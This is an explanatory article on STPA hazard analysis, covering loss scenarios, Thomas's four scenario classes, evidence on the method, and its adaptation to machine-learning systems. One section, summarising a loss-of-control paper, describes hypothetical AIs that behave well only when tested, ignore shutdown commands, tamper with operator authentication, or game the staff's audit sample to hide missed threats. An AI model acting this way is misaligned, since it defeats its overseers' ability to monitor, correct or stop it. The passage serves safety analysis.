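# STPA loss scenarios: finding the causes of unsafe control in machine-learning systems

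## How STPA explains an unsafe command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm, preferably before they build it. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the method, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) set it out for practitioners in the *STPA Handbook*. It has four steps. In the first three, analysts decide which outcomes they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and list the commands that could be dangerous. In the fourth, they ask why a controller would give a dangerous command or withhold one that safety requires, and why a good command might not have its intended effect. Each answer is a loss scenario, an account of how causes combine to bring the system into a dangerous state. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026),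 a paper on AI risk, still sorts its scenarios by these two questions.

STPA's last step has to cover accidents in which nothing broke, whereas older methods mostly look for something that did. The computer on NASA's Mars Polar Lander was supposed to cut the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs reported touchdown. The legs shook when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal, but the sensors turned the shaking into a brief touchdown signal. The software requirements did not mention this false signal. Leveson and Thomas suggest this was because the touchdown software was not supposed to be running yet, but its engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The computer shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, and the craft hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) goes through the sequence part by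 part and finds that every component performed exactly as designed.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. During a restart, unforeseen chemical reactions produced gas in the reactors. An automatic protection system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of it, as designed, but this also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. Leveson argues that software likewise causes losses by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe, and seldom by breaking. STPA therefore starts from the idea that safety is a control problem and that preventing failures is only part of solving it.

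STPA is usually contrasted with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA). *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes FMEA as a bottom-up method. The analyst divides the system into components, asks how each could fail, and follows the effect upward. For example, a software defect in the brake-pressure calculation of a car's collision avoidance system could set off the brakes for no reason and risk a crash. The analyst then scores severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplies the three into a priority number. Sulaman and colleagues note that FMEA is generally limited because it considers only a single cause of an effect. An analyst using it would have found few failures to record in the lander's legs, sensors and computer.

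STPA differs less from older methods than its advocates suggest, since the software version of FMEA also counts incorrect behaviour as a failure. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. But Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to one collision avoidance system and got similar results.

### The control loop

The fourth step is based on a simple diagram in which a controller gives commands, which STPA calls control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback about the state of that process. The controller may be a pilot, a program or a management team, and it contains a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is the controller's set of beliefs about what it controls and about the surroundings (it is not a model trained on data). The control algorithm is the rule or decision-making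 that turns those beliefs into control actions. The word "belief" is used loosely for software, where, as Leveson says, the process model may be no more than the values of some variables.

Thomas borrows four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, be able to find out the system's state, and have a model of the system. In the lander's case, the problem was in finding out the state. The computer gave the command to disable the thrusters in mid-air because its model showed the craft on the ground. The model was wrong because shaking in the legs had produced a touchdown signal. This chain is already a small loss scenario, in which each cause is one step further back around the control loop.

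Real systems stack such loops. Air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew commands the automation, and the automation operates the brakes, so the crew is a controller in one loop and a controlled process in another. The diagram of all these loops is called the control structure. An arrow in it means only that the system will include a way to send the command, not that the recipient will obey it.

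### Which commands are unsafe

Leveson and Thomas's main example is an aircraft's autobrake, which applies the wheel brakes automatically after landing if the crew has armed it. The first step is to name losses, such as injury to people or damage to the aircraft, and hazards. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. In this example, the hazard is too little deceleration after landing. The second step is to draw the control structure. The crew arms the autobrake, which sends brake commands to the hydraulics and receives the wheel speed and a signal that weight is resting on the wheels. The third step is to check each command for unsafe control actions (UCAs), since a command can be unsafe in four ways.

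| How the command is unsafe | Autobrake example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No braking during the landing roll, although the crew has armed the system |
| The controller gives it | Braking during a normal takeoff |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

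Commands that carry a quantity or a direction need extra care to classify. For example, braking that is too weak or uneven belongs in the second row. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, which is easy to believe because a command is either absent or present, and one that is present can only have the wrong content, timing or duration for its context.

A brake command is unsafe only in some contexts, so an unsafe control action (UCA) has to include the context. Leveson and Thomas insist that this context describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes them to be. "The autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" is a correct UCA. "The autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is incorrect because the false belief is a cause, and STPA looks for causes in its fourth step. An analyst who writes the belief into the UCA has settled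 on one explanation before looking for others, such as a coding error that could produce the same command even if every belief were correct.

In STPA, analysts list an unsafe control action (UCA) even when a safeguard might prevent the accident. Pilots can brake by hand if the autobrake does not, but they may not notice in time, and no engineer would design the autobrake to stay idle just because the pilots might brake instead. Analysts using STPA assume the worst case throughout and, unlike in FMEA, do not score its likelihood.

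### Why a controller would give an unsafe command

In the fourth step, the analyst works backward from each UCA to its possible causes. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons a controller would behave unsafely.

The plainest is that the controller itself fails, because its hardware breaks or loses power. An FMEA would find this one too.

An unsafe command can also come from an inadequate control algorithm. Programmers may have implemented a good specification badly, the specification may be wrong, or a rule that was once adequate may no longer be so because the system has changed. If processing delays inside the brake unit hold up the brake command, braking starts too late. For a human controller, the algorithm consists of training, procedures and experience. A crew may see a fault warning from the brake unit and leave the unit switched on because the operating procedures didn't include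 switching it off. A common flaw, according to Leveson and Thomas, is assuming that an earlier command worked. The autobrake then sends no brake command because its records show that the aircraft is already braking.

An unsafe input may also come from another controller. The *Handbook* covers this case only briefly, because the analysis of that controller's commands should already have identified it.

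The last reason, and the one with the most to unpack, is an inadequate process model. A controller can come to hold a false belief in four ways:

- It receives incorrect feedback.
- It receives correct feedback but misreads or ignores it.
- The feedback arrives late or never arrives.
- The feedback does not exist, because nobody designed it in.

Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz contributed an example of missing feedback to the *Handbook*. The rudder pedals in a certified flight simulator kept breaking, although the aircraft used the same pedals without trouble. A real aircraft pitches down slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not reproduce this movement. Pilots did not feel the stop, so they kept braking longer and harder than necessary, which stronger pedals would not have corrected.

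Late or missing feedback is especially dangerous when the controller uses default values instead. TCAS, the device that warns pilots of other aircraft nearby, starts up with values that suit an aircraft on the ground, but pilots can restart it in the air, where those values may be wrong. The beliefs behind an unsafe command may concern the present state of the process, but they may also concern what happened earlier, what will happen next, what another controller is doing, or which mode the automation is in. Crews can become badly confused when automation shuts down only partially. When ice blocked a speed probe on Air France flight 447, the autopilot shut itself off, but the flight control system kept working in a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall.

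Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to stop at "flawed process model", because nobody can design a safeguard against the flaw without knowing its cause. If the feedback was at fault, the analyst traces it back to its source. The controller may have received no feedback because the signal was lost after the sensor sent it, the sensor did not respond, the thing to be measured never reached the sensor, or there was no sensor. Or the feedback may have been inadequate because the link corrupted it, the sensor was inaccurate, slow or wrongly configured, or the sensor could never have measured the information the controller needed. Accurate feedback can also mislead. For example, if the wheels lock while the aircraft slides, the sensor correctly reports a wheel speed of zero even though the aircraft is still moving.

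### The autobrake, from command to scenario

In the first UCA in the table, the crew has armed the autobrake, but it does not brake as the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing. One belief that could explain this is that the aircraft has already stopped. The analyst then looks for a cause of that belief and finds one in the anti-skid function, which pulses the brakes when the wheels skid. While anti-skid operates, the wheel speed signal may briefly drop to zero. In the resulting scenario, the controller interprets that zero as meaning the aircraft is stationary and sends no brake command, so the aircraft slows too little. No part has failed in this scenario, because the controller received the intended feedback but misinterpreted it.

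A belief that the aircraft is still in the air would have the same result, and it would arise if no touchdown signal arrived. Leveson and Thomas first print this scenario unfinished, with a "Why?" in place of the ending, and then show how to complete it. The analyst starts from the true state given in the UCA (the aircraft is on the runway) and asks how the signal could still be missing. The wheels may hydroplane and turn too slowly to register. A filter may delay the wheel speed reading. A crosswind landing may produce conflicting indications of air and ground. The wheel speed sensors or air-ground switches may fail.

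Only the last two of these involve a broken part, and the remedies have little in common. A more reliable sensor would not help with hydroplaning. In that case, the controller would need evidence of landing that does not depend on the wheels turning.

Thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft, are dangerous in flight, so software blocks them until it detects a landing. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose wheels hydroplaned on a very wet runway. The software kept the reversers locked, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind and the weight switches did not trigger. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers still stowed, the engines drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.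 The software still treated the aircraft as airborne and the pilots wrongly assumed it would release the reversers, and neither controller's mistake alone accounts for the crash.

### Why a safe command would not work

The second question of the fourth step concerns cases where the controller gave the right command. For the command to take effect, the control path has to carry it to the controlled process, and the process has to respond to it.

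On the control path, the command may never reach the actuator (the part that carries it out), the actuator may not respond or may respond badly, or its action may not reach the process. For example, the autobrake may send the brake command, but a wiring error blocks it, the actuator fails, or the actuator responds too slowly to brake hard enough. A failed hydraulic valve can also apply the brakes during takeoff when the autobrake has sent no command. In a 2013 incident, an airliner had a system that opened and closed valves to clear smoke from a malfunctioning battery. The same malfunction shut down the unit that powered the system, so the valves could not move. An analyst who examined the battery and the valves separately could easily miss that link.

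The controlled process may also receive the command but not respond as it should. Hydraulic pressure may be too low, or someone may earlier have switched the wheel brakes into an alternate mode that bypasses the autobrake. The brakes may also work but fail to slow the aircraft because the wheels are hydroplaning. A wet runway therefore appears twice in the analysis, since it can also keep the controller from detecting the landing, and both problems can occur on the same landing.

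A delayed command may be safe when given but unsafe by the time it takes effect. On a military aircraft, a maintenance worker set a mechanical interlock to hold the bomb bay door open while working in its path. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close, but the interlock held it open and the command stayed pending for several hours. When the worker released the interlock, the door closed and the worker died, although both the interlock and the door had worked as intended.

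When the controlled process is a person or an organisation, the same question covers instructions that the recipient never gets, or gets but does not follow. Leveson and Thomas add that disobeying an instruction sometimes prevents the loss.

### Why a list of causes is not enough

According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in this step is to list single factors, such as "wheel speed sensor failure", "delayed feedback" or "loss of power". Even if every item is correct, the list does not show how the factors interact, tends to miss indirect factors, and leaves out combinations. They write that considering factors one at a time "essentially reduces to a FMEA".

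Leveson's earlier book spoke of "causal factors", and Japanese practitioners adopted the term "hazard causal factors". Shigeru Kanemoto's *STPA 分析での HCF（ハザード因果要因）から LS(損失シナリオ）への変遷の理由* (2025), a JASA note for Japan's embedded-systems industry, explains why "loss scenarios" replaced that term in the step's name. Kanemoto remembers Leveson saying on a visit to Japan in 2015 that the old term had been a mistake because it led people to treat the causes of accidents as a checklist. Kanemoto's committee had been calling the items "guide words" and changed this to "hint words".

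Somewhat awkwardly, the *Handbook* itself supplies long lists of causes, but it intends them as prompts. An appendix says that its guidance is "almost surely incomplete" and not a checklist, and that analysts have to think about how their particular system works, with help from people who know its design and operation. The *Handbook* also argues that it is hopeless to collect everything that could go wrong in a complex system and then test each item for danger. Working backward from the hazards and the UCAs may still leave many causes to examine, but orders of magnitude fewer.

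The scenarios depend heavily on the analysts. Two competent teams could start from the same UCA and write different scenarios, and the 2018 procedure includes no way to tell which team missed something. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a stricter procedure partly for this reason.

### Adding an adversary

The causes described so far are accidental. To cover deliberate attacks, Leveson and Thomas add one question at each point of the analysis. They ask whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw in the control algorithm, whether one could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or disclose feedback or commands on their way to the process, and whether one could interfere with the controlled process to the same effect.

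The scenarios need very little rewriting to cover deliberate attacks. In the first half of the analysis, the autobrake registers the aircraft as airborne because no touchdown signal has arrived. The analyst lists hydroplaning and failed switches as possible causes, then adds an attacker who fakes a low wheel speed, blocks the true reading or cuts the power to the sensors. In the second half, an attacker floods the link so that the brake command never gets through, or injects the command that puts the brakes into the alternate mode. The incorrect airborne status and the missing deceleration are the same as before. Leveson therefore says that STPA does not distinguish intentional from unintentional causes.

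The worst-case assumption helps with deliberate attacks, because a score for how often a fault occurs is little use when an attacker can choose when to cause it. STPA handles disclosure of information less well. A spy who only reads the wheel speed signal doesn't change the controller's process model or its commands, so the aircraft brakes as usual. That attack appears in the analysis only if the stakeholders counted leaked information as a loss in the first step.

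## The four classes of scenario and how each is worked out

STPA users told Thomas that finding unsafe control actions (UCAs) worked well, but that the last step, finding scenarios, "feels ad-hoc". A UCA is a sentence with fixed slots for the controller, the type of error, the command and the context, for example "the computer gives the shift-to-park command while the vehicle is moving". A reviewer can go through the list of commands and see which combinations are missing. For scenarios, analysts had a diagram of the control loop with possible flaws written around it and the question "why?", and beginners could get stuck. Thomas therefore gave scenarios fixed sentence structures too.

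### Where the loop goes wrong

Thomas sorts scenarios into four classes, according to which part of the control loop goes wrong:

1. Unsafe controller behaviour: an input correctly shows the controller the context, and the controller still gives the unsafe command or withholds the necessary one.
2. Unsafe feedback: the context is real, but the feedback and other inputs do not adequately show it.
3. Unsafe control execution: the controller acts safely, but the process receives something else.
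4. Unsafe process behaviour: the process receives the right command, or rightly receives none, and behaves unsafely anyway.

Thomas's four classes correspond to scenario types already in the *Handbook*. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) counts two types there, with two subtypes each. Thomas added the exact wording and a different order of work.

For any one UCA, the four classes cover every case. Suppose the process does what the UCA would have made it do. Either the controller gave the unsafe command or it did not. If it did, its inputs either showed the true context or did not. If it did not, either the process received the unsafe command anyway, or it received the right one and responded incorrectly. Thomas writes that the formal structure can enable mathematical proofs of coverage, and a proof for the classes would probably look like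 this. It would not show that the analysts had listed every UCA or found every cause within each class.

### Sixteen templates

Combining the four classes with the four types of UCA gives sixteen sentence templates. The table shows the four templates for a command that is unsafe when given, filled in for the Mars Polar Lander. The UCA is "the thruster controller disables the thrusters while the lander is in the air".

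| Class | Template | Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The controller gives the command in the context. Its input correctly shows the context. | The computer disables the thrusters in the air, although the touchdown input correctly shows the lander in the air. |
| Unsafe feedback | The input does not adequately show the context. The context is true. | The touchdown feedback does not show that the lander is in the air, but it is. |
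| Unsafe control execution | The controller does not give the command in the context. The process receives it. | The computer sends no disable command in the air, but the lander receives one. |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The process does not receive the command in the context. It behaves as if it had. | The thrusters receive no disable command in the air, but stop working. |

In the last two rows, the analyst supposes that the controller did the right thing and asks how the same result could still occur. If the UCA is a missing brake command, the analyst supposes that the autobrake does send the command, but the hydraulics never receive it, or they receive it and the wheels do not brake. If the UCA concerns timing, the command leaves the controller on time but reaches the process late. If it concerns duration, the process receives a command of the right length but responds for too long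 or not long enough.

An analyst can write these sentences from a correct UCA without knowing the causes, so software can do part of the work. Fifty UCAs give two hundred broad scenarios before the analyst consults any experts.

### From broad scenarios to detailed ones

Thomas's procedure runs from the top down, unlike the *Handbook*'s backward search. The analyst first writes broad scenarios and looks for broad solutions to them. These solutions may change the structure, for example by adding feedback or removing a controller, or change behaviour, for example with a rule about what the controller must do in a given context. The analyst then uses design details to refine the scenarios and looks for solutions to the refined versions. In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) calls for refinement only where the broad stage has not produced a solution. This can save a lot of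 work. For example, a mechanical lock that keeps the engines running until the craft has landed protects against many causes of early shutdown, so the analyst doesn't have to list them.

To refine a scenario, the analyst asks what could make it happen, first with a failure and then without one. The simplest way is to ask engineers who know the system, which took under fifteen minutes in one real project. For more rigour, Thomas offers a generic model of the controller with six parts, any of which might explain an unsafe command despite a correct input:

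- Its responsibilities may call for the command. Designers may have fixed these in advance, another controller may set them during operation, or the controller may develop them itself.
- Its decision-making may include a fallback strategy that triggers the command.
- Its beliefs about the process may be false.
- It may misinterpret its inputs, for example by trusting the wrong one when two conflict.
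- Its current mode may make it ignore the correct input and use another.
- Some other input may be wrong, or may signal an emergency that overrides the correct one.

Thomas reuses the four types of UCA to trace how a false belief arose. The controller may never update the belief, leaving it at its start-up default. Or it may update the belief wrongly, update it too early or too late, or stop updating it too soon or too late.

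The analyst stops refining unsafe controller behaviour at the controller's boundary, once they know which inputs would produce the command. The causes of a wrong input are analysed under the unsafe feedback class. If the input was itself an unsafe command from another controller, the analyst adds it to the list of UCAs and analyses it in the same way. Stopping at the boundary saves the analyst from tracing the same faulty sensor again for every command that depends on it.

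### The lander in all four classes

The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can be certain what happened. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, gives early engine shutdown as the most probable cause.

This sequence starts in the unsafe feedback class, where the lander is in the air and the touchdown feedback does not show it. Thomas has the analyst assume that the sensor works, rather than start by asking how the sensors could fail. Asking about failure can produce a reassuring answer: in a safety assessment Thomas imagines, all three sensors would have to fail together to give the software a false touchdown report, and the likelihood of that is one in a billion. In Thomas's simplified version, a working sensor reports touchdown when vibration passes some threshold. The scenario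 fixes the sensor's output as "touchdown", so the vibration must have been above the threshold. The analyst can now ask the engineers what could make the footpads vibrate that much while the lander is still in the air. Two answers are the legs unfolding and the jolt of the parachute opening. The analyst can reach this question without knowing anything about landing legs, although answering it takes someone who does.

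The real sensors were magnetic, one in each of the three legs, and ground tests had shown that unfolding the legs set off the sensors. The software accepted any signal that lasted two readings in a row, as most of these false signals did. The JPL Special Review Board therefore considered it almost certain that at least one leg had produced a false touchdown signal. The software was supposed to ignore any signal from before it began checking for touchdown late in the descent, but it kept the earlier one.

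The legs had finished unfolding by the time the software began checking, so the sensor readings were presumably correct again and only the stored signal was wrong. The accident therefore also fits the unsafe controller behaviour class, where the computer cuts the engines although its input correctly shows the lander in the air. One of Thomas's broad solutions for that class is a rule that the software must not cut the engines without an active landing indication, which would have made the stored signal harmless. For the unsafe feedback class, Thomas suggests using the radar altimeter as a second source, filtering out brief signals, or choosing a sensor that does not depend on vibration.

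Thomas also refines the controller class with a hypothetical example in which the computer ignores the touchdown sensors whenever the software flags a fault during the descent. The designers could provide a way to clear the fault, or have the computer accept two sensors out of three instead of ignoring them all.

For unsafe control execution, Thomas gives only the broad scenario in the table for the lander, but lists causes from other projects that would fit it. Another controller may send the same command, an earlier command may sit in a buffer and run late, or an attacker may fake one. In one project the controller sent commands with an "ignore" marker, and an expert questioned whether the receiving process would recognize it.

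In the lander's unsafe process behaviour scenario, the thrusters stop without any command. The board identified possible causes without using STPA. The descent engines fired in pulses, and the resulting pressure waves in the fuel system could have damaged valves. Cold could also have partly blocked the tank outlets. The board could not rule out either cause, but the evidence it reviewed pointed against both. It rejected a third possibility, that the craft ran out of fuel. A template can lead the analyst to ask why thrusters might stop by themselves, but identifying a cause such as pressure waves takes a propulsion engineer.

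Thomas says that the safety assessment overlooked the missing software rule because it relied on methods that look for failures. According to the board, however, a team of more than 50 senior experts drew up a fault tree for the landing after NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999. A fault tree is a diagram that works down from an unwanted event to its possible causes. The tree included a premature touchdown signal, but the team accepted the contractor's description of how the software worked and had no remaining concerns. Thomas may mean the assessment during development, in which case both accounts can be right. But the later team identified the right scenario and the lander was still lost, so a complete list of scenarios would not have been enough without a check of the software itself.

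### Do analysts find more, and do they agree?

Thomas lists fourteen applications of the new procedure since 2016, in nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, cars and software, including work with Google and Qualcomm. All fourteen found critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. Some revealed serious flaws, including ones in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification and ones that would have caused large outages in online services about a week later. This is good evidence that the procedure finds real problems, but weaker evidence that the four classes are the reason, because a second careful look at a complex system will often find something new whatever the method. Six of the fourteen are MIT theses, and Thomas, who works at MIT, took part in at least four others.

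Thomas also reports that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. Thomas lists better consistency and less dependence on the analyst among its advantages, but gives no measurements of either.

Independent studies have tested only other forms of STPA. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students in STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis. Three groups of seven analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, with each group using a different method for each system. With STPA they found on average 44% of the software safety requirements found by any method, against 33% with FMEA and 23% with fault trees. STPA took 116 minutes on average, and the other two took 94 and 88. Each average comes from only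 three group sessions. The percentages count only requirements that at least one group found, so those that every group missed did not count against any method. The groups also merged their members' lists, so agreement between individuals can't be measured.

*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, by McCormack, Read and Hulme, compared four methods against a benchmark analysis of an invented workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But a single analyst applied each method, so the results could reflect the analyst's skill rather than the quality of the method.

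*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) measured how consistent analysts were with their own earlier results and how well those results matched a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks of the three methods studied, but its reliability and accuracy were only weak to moderate, with no significant difference between the methods. The study did not measure agreement between different analysts, which is unlikely to be much higher than an analyst's agreement with their own earlier results.

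*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes a study that would show whether analysts reach the same results, but leaves it for others to carry out. Several analysts would apply the method independently to one system and compare their UCAs and scenarios. The paper also notes that analysts with different perspectives draw the control structure differently. Thomas's templates cannot remove this source of disagreement, because two teams with different diagrams will fill in the templates with different controllers and commands.

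Pooling the work of several people may help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested a related method, Net-HARMS, against an expert analysis. Individual participants did poorly, but their combined results were significantly better. Thomas recommends a core team from several disciplines, led by someone who knows STPA well, with specialists available to answer questions that arise from the templates.

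## Adapting the analysis to machine-learning systems

In both versions of the fourth step, the analyst asks whether a controller had false beliefs or acted wrongly on true ones. For the autobrake, an engineer can check this in the software, which stores "the aircraft is on the ground" as a variable and has a separate rule for when to brake. In machine learning, nobody writes such a variable or rule. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs score well, and the resulting learned model turns sensor readings into commands in one long calculation. Suppose a learned model controls a car's brakes and the car does not brake for a pedestrian. The model may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or it may have detected the pedestrian and still rated braking too low. The brakes receive the same signal either way, but the first fault calls for better training data and the second for a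 change in what the training rewards.

Most adaptations of STPA work around this problem by treating the learned model as the controlled process, or by looking for causes in the decisions of the people who built it.

### The AI as the controlled process

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats the AI as part of the controlled process. (STAMP is Leveson's theory of accidents, on which STPA is based.) The controller is human, for example the staff of a company that runs an AI service. The process model is therefore what the staff believe about the AI, which an analyst can learn by asking them. For each part of the control loop, the paper lists characteristics of AI that could cause trouble there, as prompts for finding scenarios.

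The control algorithm is how the staff decide when to intervene. One prompt for finding scenarios is that AI is valuable and people come to depend on it. In the matching scenario, the staff know they should take the system offline but do not, because the company needs the revenue, a critical service would stop, powerful investors object, or managers have staked their reputations on the project. This could happen with any profitable technology. A prompt more specific to AI is that the system may act faster than people can react. Staff then have to act on predictions of what it will do next, and those predictions may be poor.

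For the process model, the prompts cover what the staff may not know about the AI: its goals, its capabilities, its past behaviour, how much it can tell about its own situation, and how updates or new surroundings have changed it. For example, the developers may have specified a training objective slightly different from the one they intended, and their tests may not distinguish between the two. The staff believe that the AI pursues the intended objective, and they see no evidence otherwise until the two objectives call for different actions. A worse case is an AI that can recognise tests and behaves as intended only during them. The staff may also overestimate the AI and rely on it for a task it cannot do.

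The prompts for the controlled process cover commands that arrive but have no effect. The AI may have goals other than the intended ones, or rank the intended goals differently, and comply only when a command does not conflict with its goals. Barrett and colleagues include the case where the AI ignores a command because obeying it would be dangerous, much as Leveson and Thomas noted for people. They classify a disregarded shutdown command in two ways. In their text the AI does not carry out the command, while in their table the staff never give it because they are wrong about the AI's goals. Both can be true of the same system, in which case correcting the staff's beliefs will not be enough to make the shutdown command work.

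Commands to an AI service include new instructions, extra filters and, in extreme cases, shutdown. Software updates may require teams of people, and slow or faulty network links can delay both commands and feedback. Barrett and colleagues add a scenario in which the AI tampers with operator authentication so that it can treat a real operator as an impostor. For feedback, they think methods that examine a learned model's inner workings are better suited to development than to operation, which leaves staff to judge the AI by its behaviour.

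The worked example is an invented intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag planned bombings. Staff check a sample of flagged and unflagged chats and update the agent when it performs badly. The unsafe control action (UCA) is leaving an inadequate agent in service. Staff might do this simply because they miscalculate its error rate from the sample. In a less obvious scenario, the agent has information about how staff choose the sample. It handles the chats they will check correctly and misses threats in the others, so they conclude that it works well and correct nothing. Each report is accurate, like a zero speed reading from a locked wheel, but it misleads staff about the chats they did not check. Staff also have feedback that does not depend on the sample, because they compare the agent's flags with threats they learn about elsewhere.

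Barrett and colleagues limit their analysis to AI in operation under a human controller. They leave out systems with several AI agents, systems that improve themselves or change their own training, systems with no single controller, controllers that combine people and AI, and people who deliberately undermine control. These are some of the hardest cases to control, so the prompts cover simpler ones. They report that their example went smoothly, but they invented it, applied their own prompts to it, and did not compare the results with those of another method.

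They also consider the objection that if nobody can control a very advanced AI, there is no effective control structure to draw. They reply that trying to draw one may show designers that they should not build the system.

### Following the causes back into training

Staff who discover that an AI pursues the wrong objective still need to know how it came to do so. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned models, most often self-driving vehicles. In 29 of them, the control structure covered only the system in operation, although the cause of a failure may lie in the data or the training. None of the papers analysed anything smaller than a whole component, so none examined the inside of a learned model.

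Qi and colleagues proposed an extension, DeepSTPA, to fill both gaps, and tried it on an automatic emergency brake that uses deep reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the system tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for each. A neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. On the road, the controller generally picks the action with the highest estimate.

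An earlier STPA of such a brake had a control structure with sensors, a controller and actuators. DeepSTPA adds the developers as controllers. Their control actions, which can be unsafe, include designing the reward and the simulated traffic, choosing the training settings and planning the tests. The analysis starts in operation with a familiar UCA, in which the braking component does not send the correct signal. The analyst then follows the arrows back through testing and training to look for causes. A developer may have chosen a wrong training setting, or left a secondary goal out of the reward, so that the network never learned to pursue it and sends the wrong signal when that goal matters. Leveson and Thomas allow people and organisations as controllers, so an analyst using plain STPA could also include the developers. Qi and colleagues say that plain STPA cannot find these UCAs, but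 that limit comes from the earlier diagram.

The extension into the network's layers is less convincing. One UCA in the case study is that a layer scans the input in windows that are too large and loses detail. Another is that the network's reward estimates differ from the true values. Qi and colleagues list four causes of the poor estimates, including rewards that come too rarely during training and poor performance on new data. These are single factors of the kind Leveson and Thomas warn against, and none explains how this car would fail to brake in a particular situation. One proposed remedy is to have the network learn from stored past experience, but the developers in the case study already configure a store for that purpose. Dividing a network into layers also does not divide it into beliefs and a decision rule, so the original difficulty remains.

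Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive in finding hazards and causes and plain STPA as partial, but they also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult to use. These ratings are their own judgments, and they give no counts to support them. A larger diagram with more commands will almost always produce more UCAs, whether or not the additional ones matter.

### What practitioners thought of it

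For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners who would have to do this work. The practitioners came from six companies, and all of them assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviews took place in the summer of 2022 and lasted about an hour each. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed each for about ten minutes. The practitioners had no expertise in safety engineering, so their answers are first impressions.

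The practitioners welcomed the structure because their own assessments varied from project to project and they had no agreed definition of risk. Many liked that STPA begins with stakeholders and what they stand to lose, and several saw value in placing a learned model within a larger set of decisions. They found FMEA more familiar, because some already did something similar, but thought it covered little of how people use a system.

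The practitioners' doubts were mostly about their employers. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire a new kind of person and change their incentives. Product teams earn credit for launching features, and risk assessment slows launches. STPA would also require more coordination between teams than FMEA, and the practitioners wanted concrete evidence that it works before making that effort.

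Other doubts concerned the method itself. An ethicist warned that a diagram of commands and feedback would replace social relations with inadequate substitutes. Several practitioners asked how anyone could analyse a general-purpose model that has no defined use. A research scientist said that the functions of a large learned model are spread through it, so "the boundaries are not there anymore". This is the same difficulty that arises with beliefs and decision rules.

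The practitioners said it would be hard to know where to stop looking for causes when identifying loss scenarios, but the interviews didn't leave enough time for adequate feedback on that step. The study therefore provides useful evidence about whether companies would adopt STPA, but very little about whether identifying loss scenarios, its last step, works on learned models.

### Social harms as losses, teams as controllers

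*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon, 2023) applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. The study covered three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with others in a product, and use. Together, the two methods revealed functional, social and ethical problems in the way models, users and development teams interact, even though the analysts knew little about the models.

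Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) document the STPA half of this work and two further case studies in *From Silos to Systems*. They used these to develop the PHASE guideline (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The table shows the STPA results for text-to-image models. The "responsible AI team" is the group inside the company that sets ethical and legal requirements.

| Stage | Main controllers | UCAs | Example of a loss scenario |
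|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Responsible AI team, product team, automatic filter | 22 | The responsible AI team has too many reviews and sends its requirements late. The product team goes ahead with outdated filters, and harmful images stay in the data. |
| Building the product | The same two teams, a filter for prompts, the image model, a filter for pictures | 16 | Nobody updates filter settings chosen for a different use, so the product blocks legitimate requests. |
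| Use by a filmmaker | Client, filmmaker, viewer, image product, finished video | 9 | The client's instructions are unclear, and the filmmaker produces a storyboard that the client did not want. |

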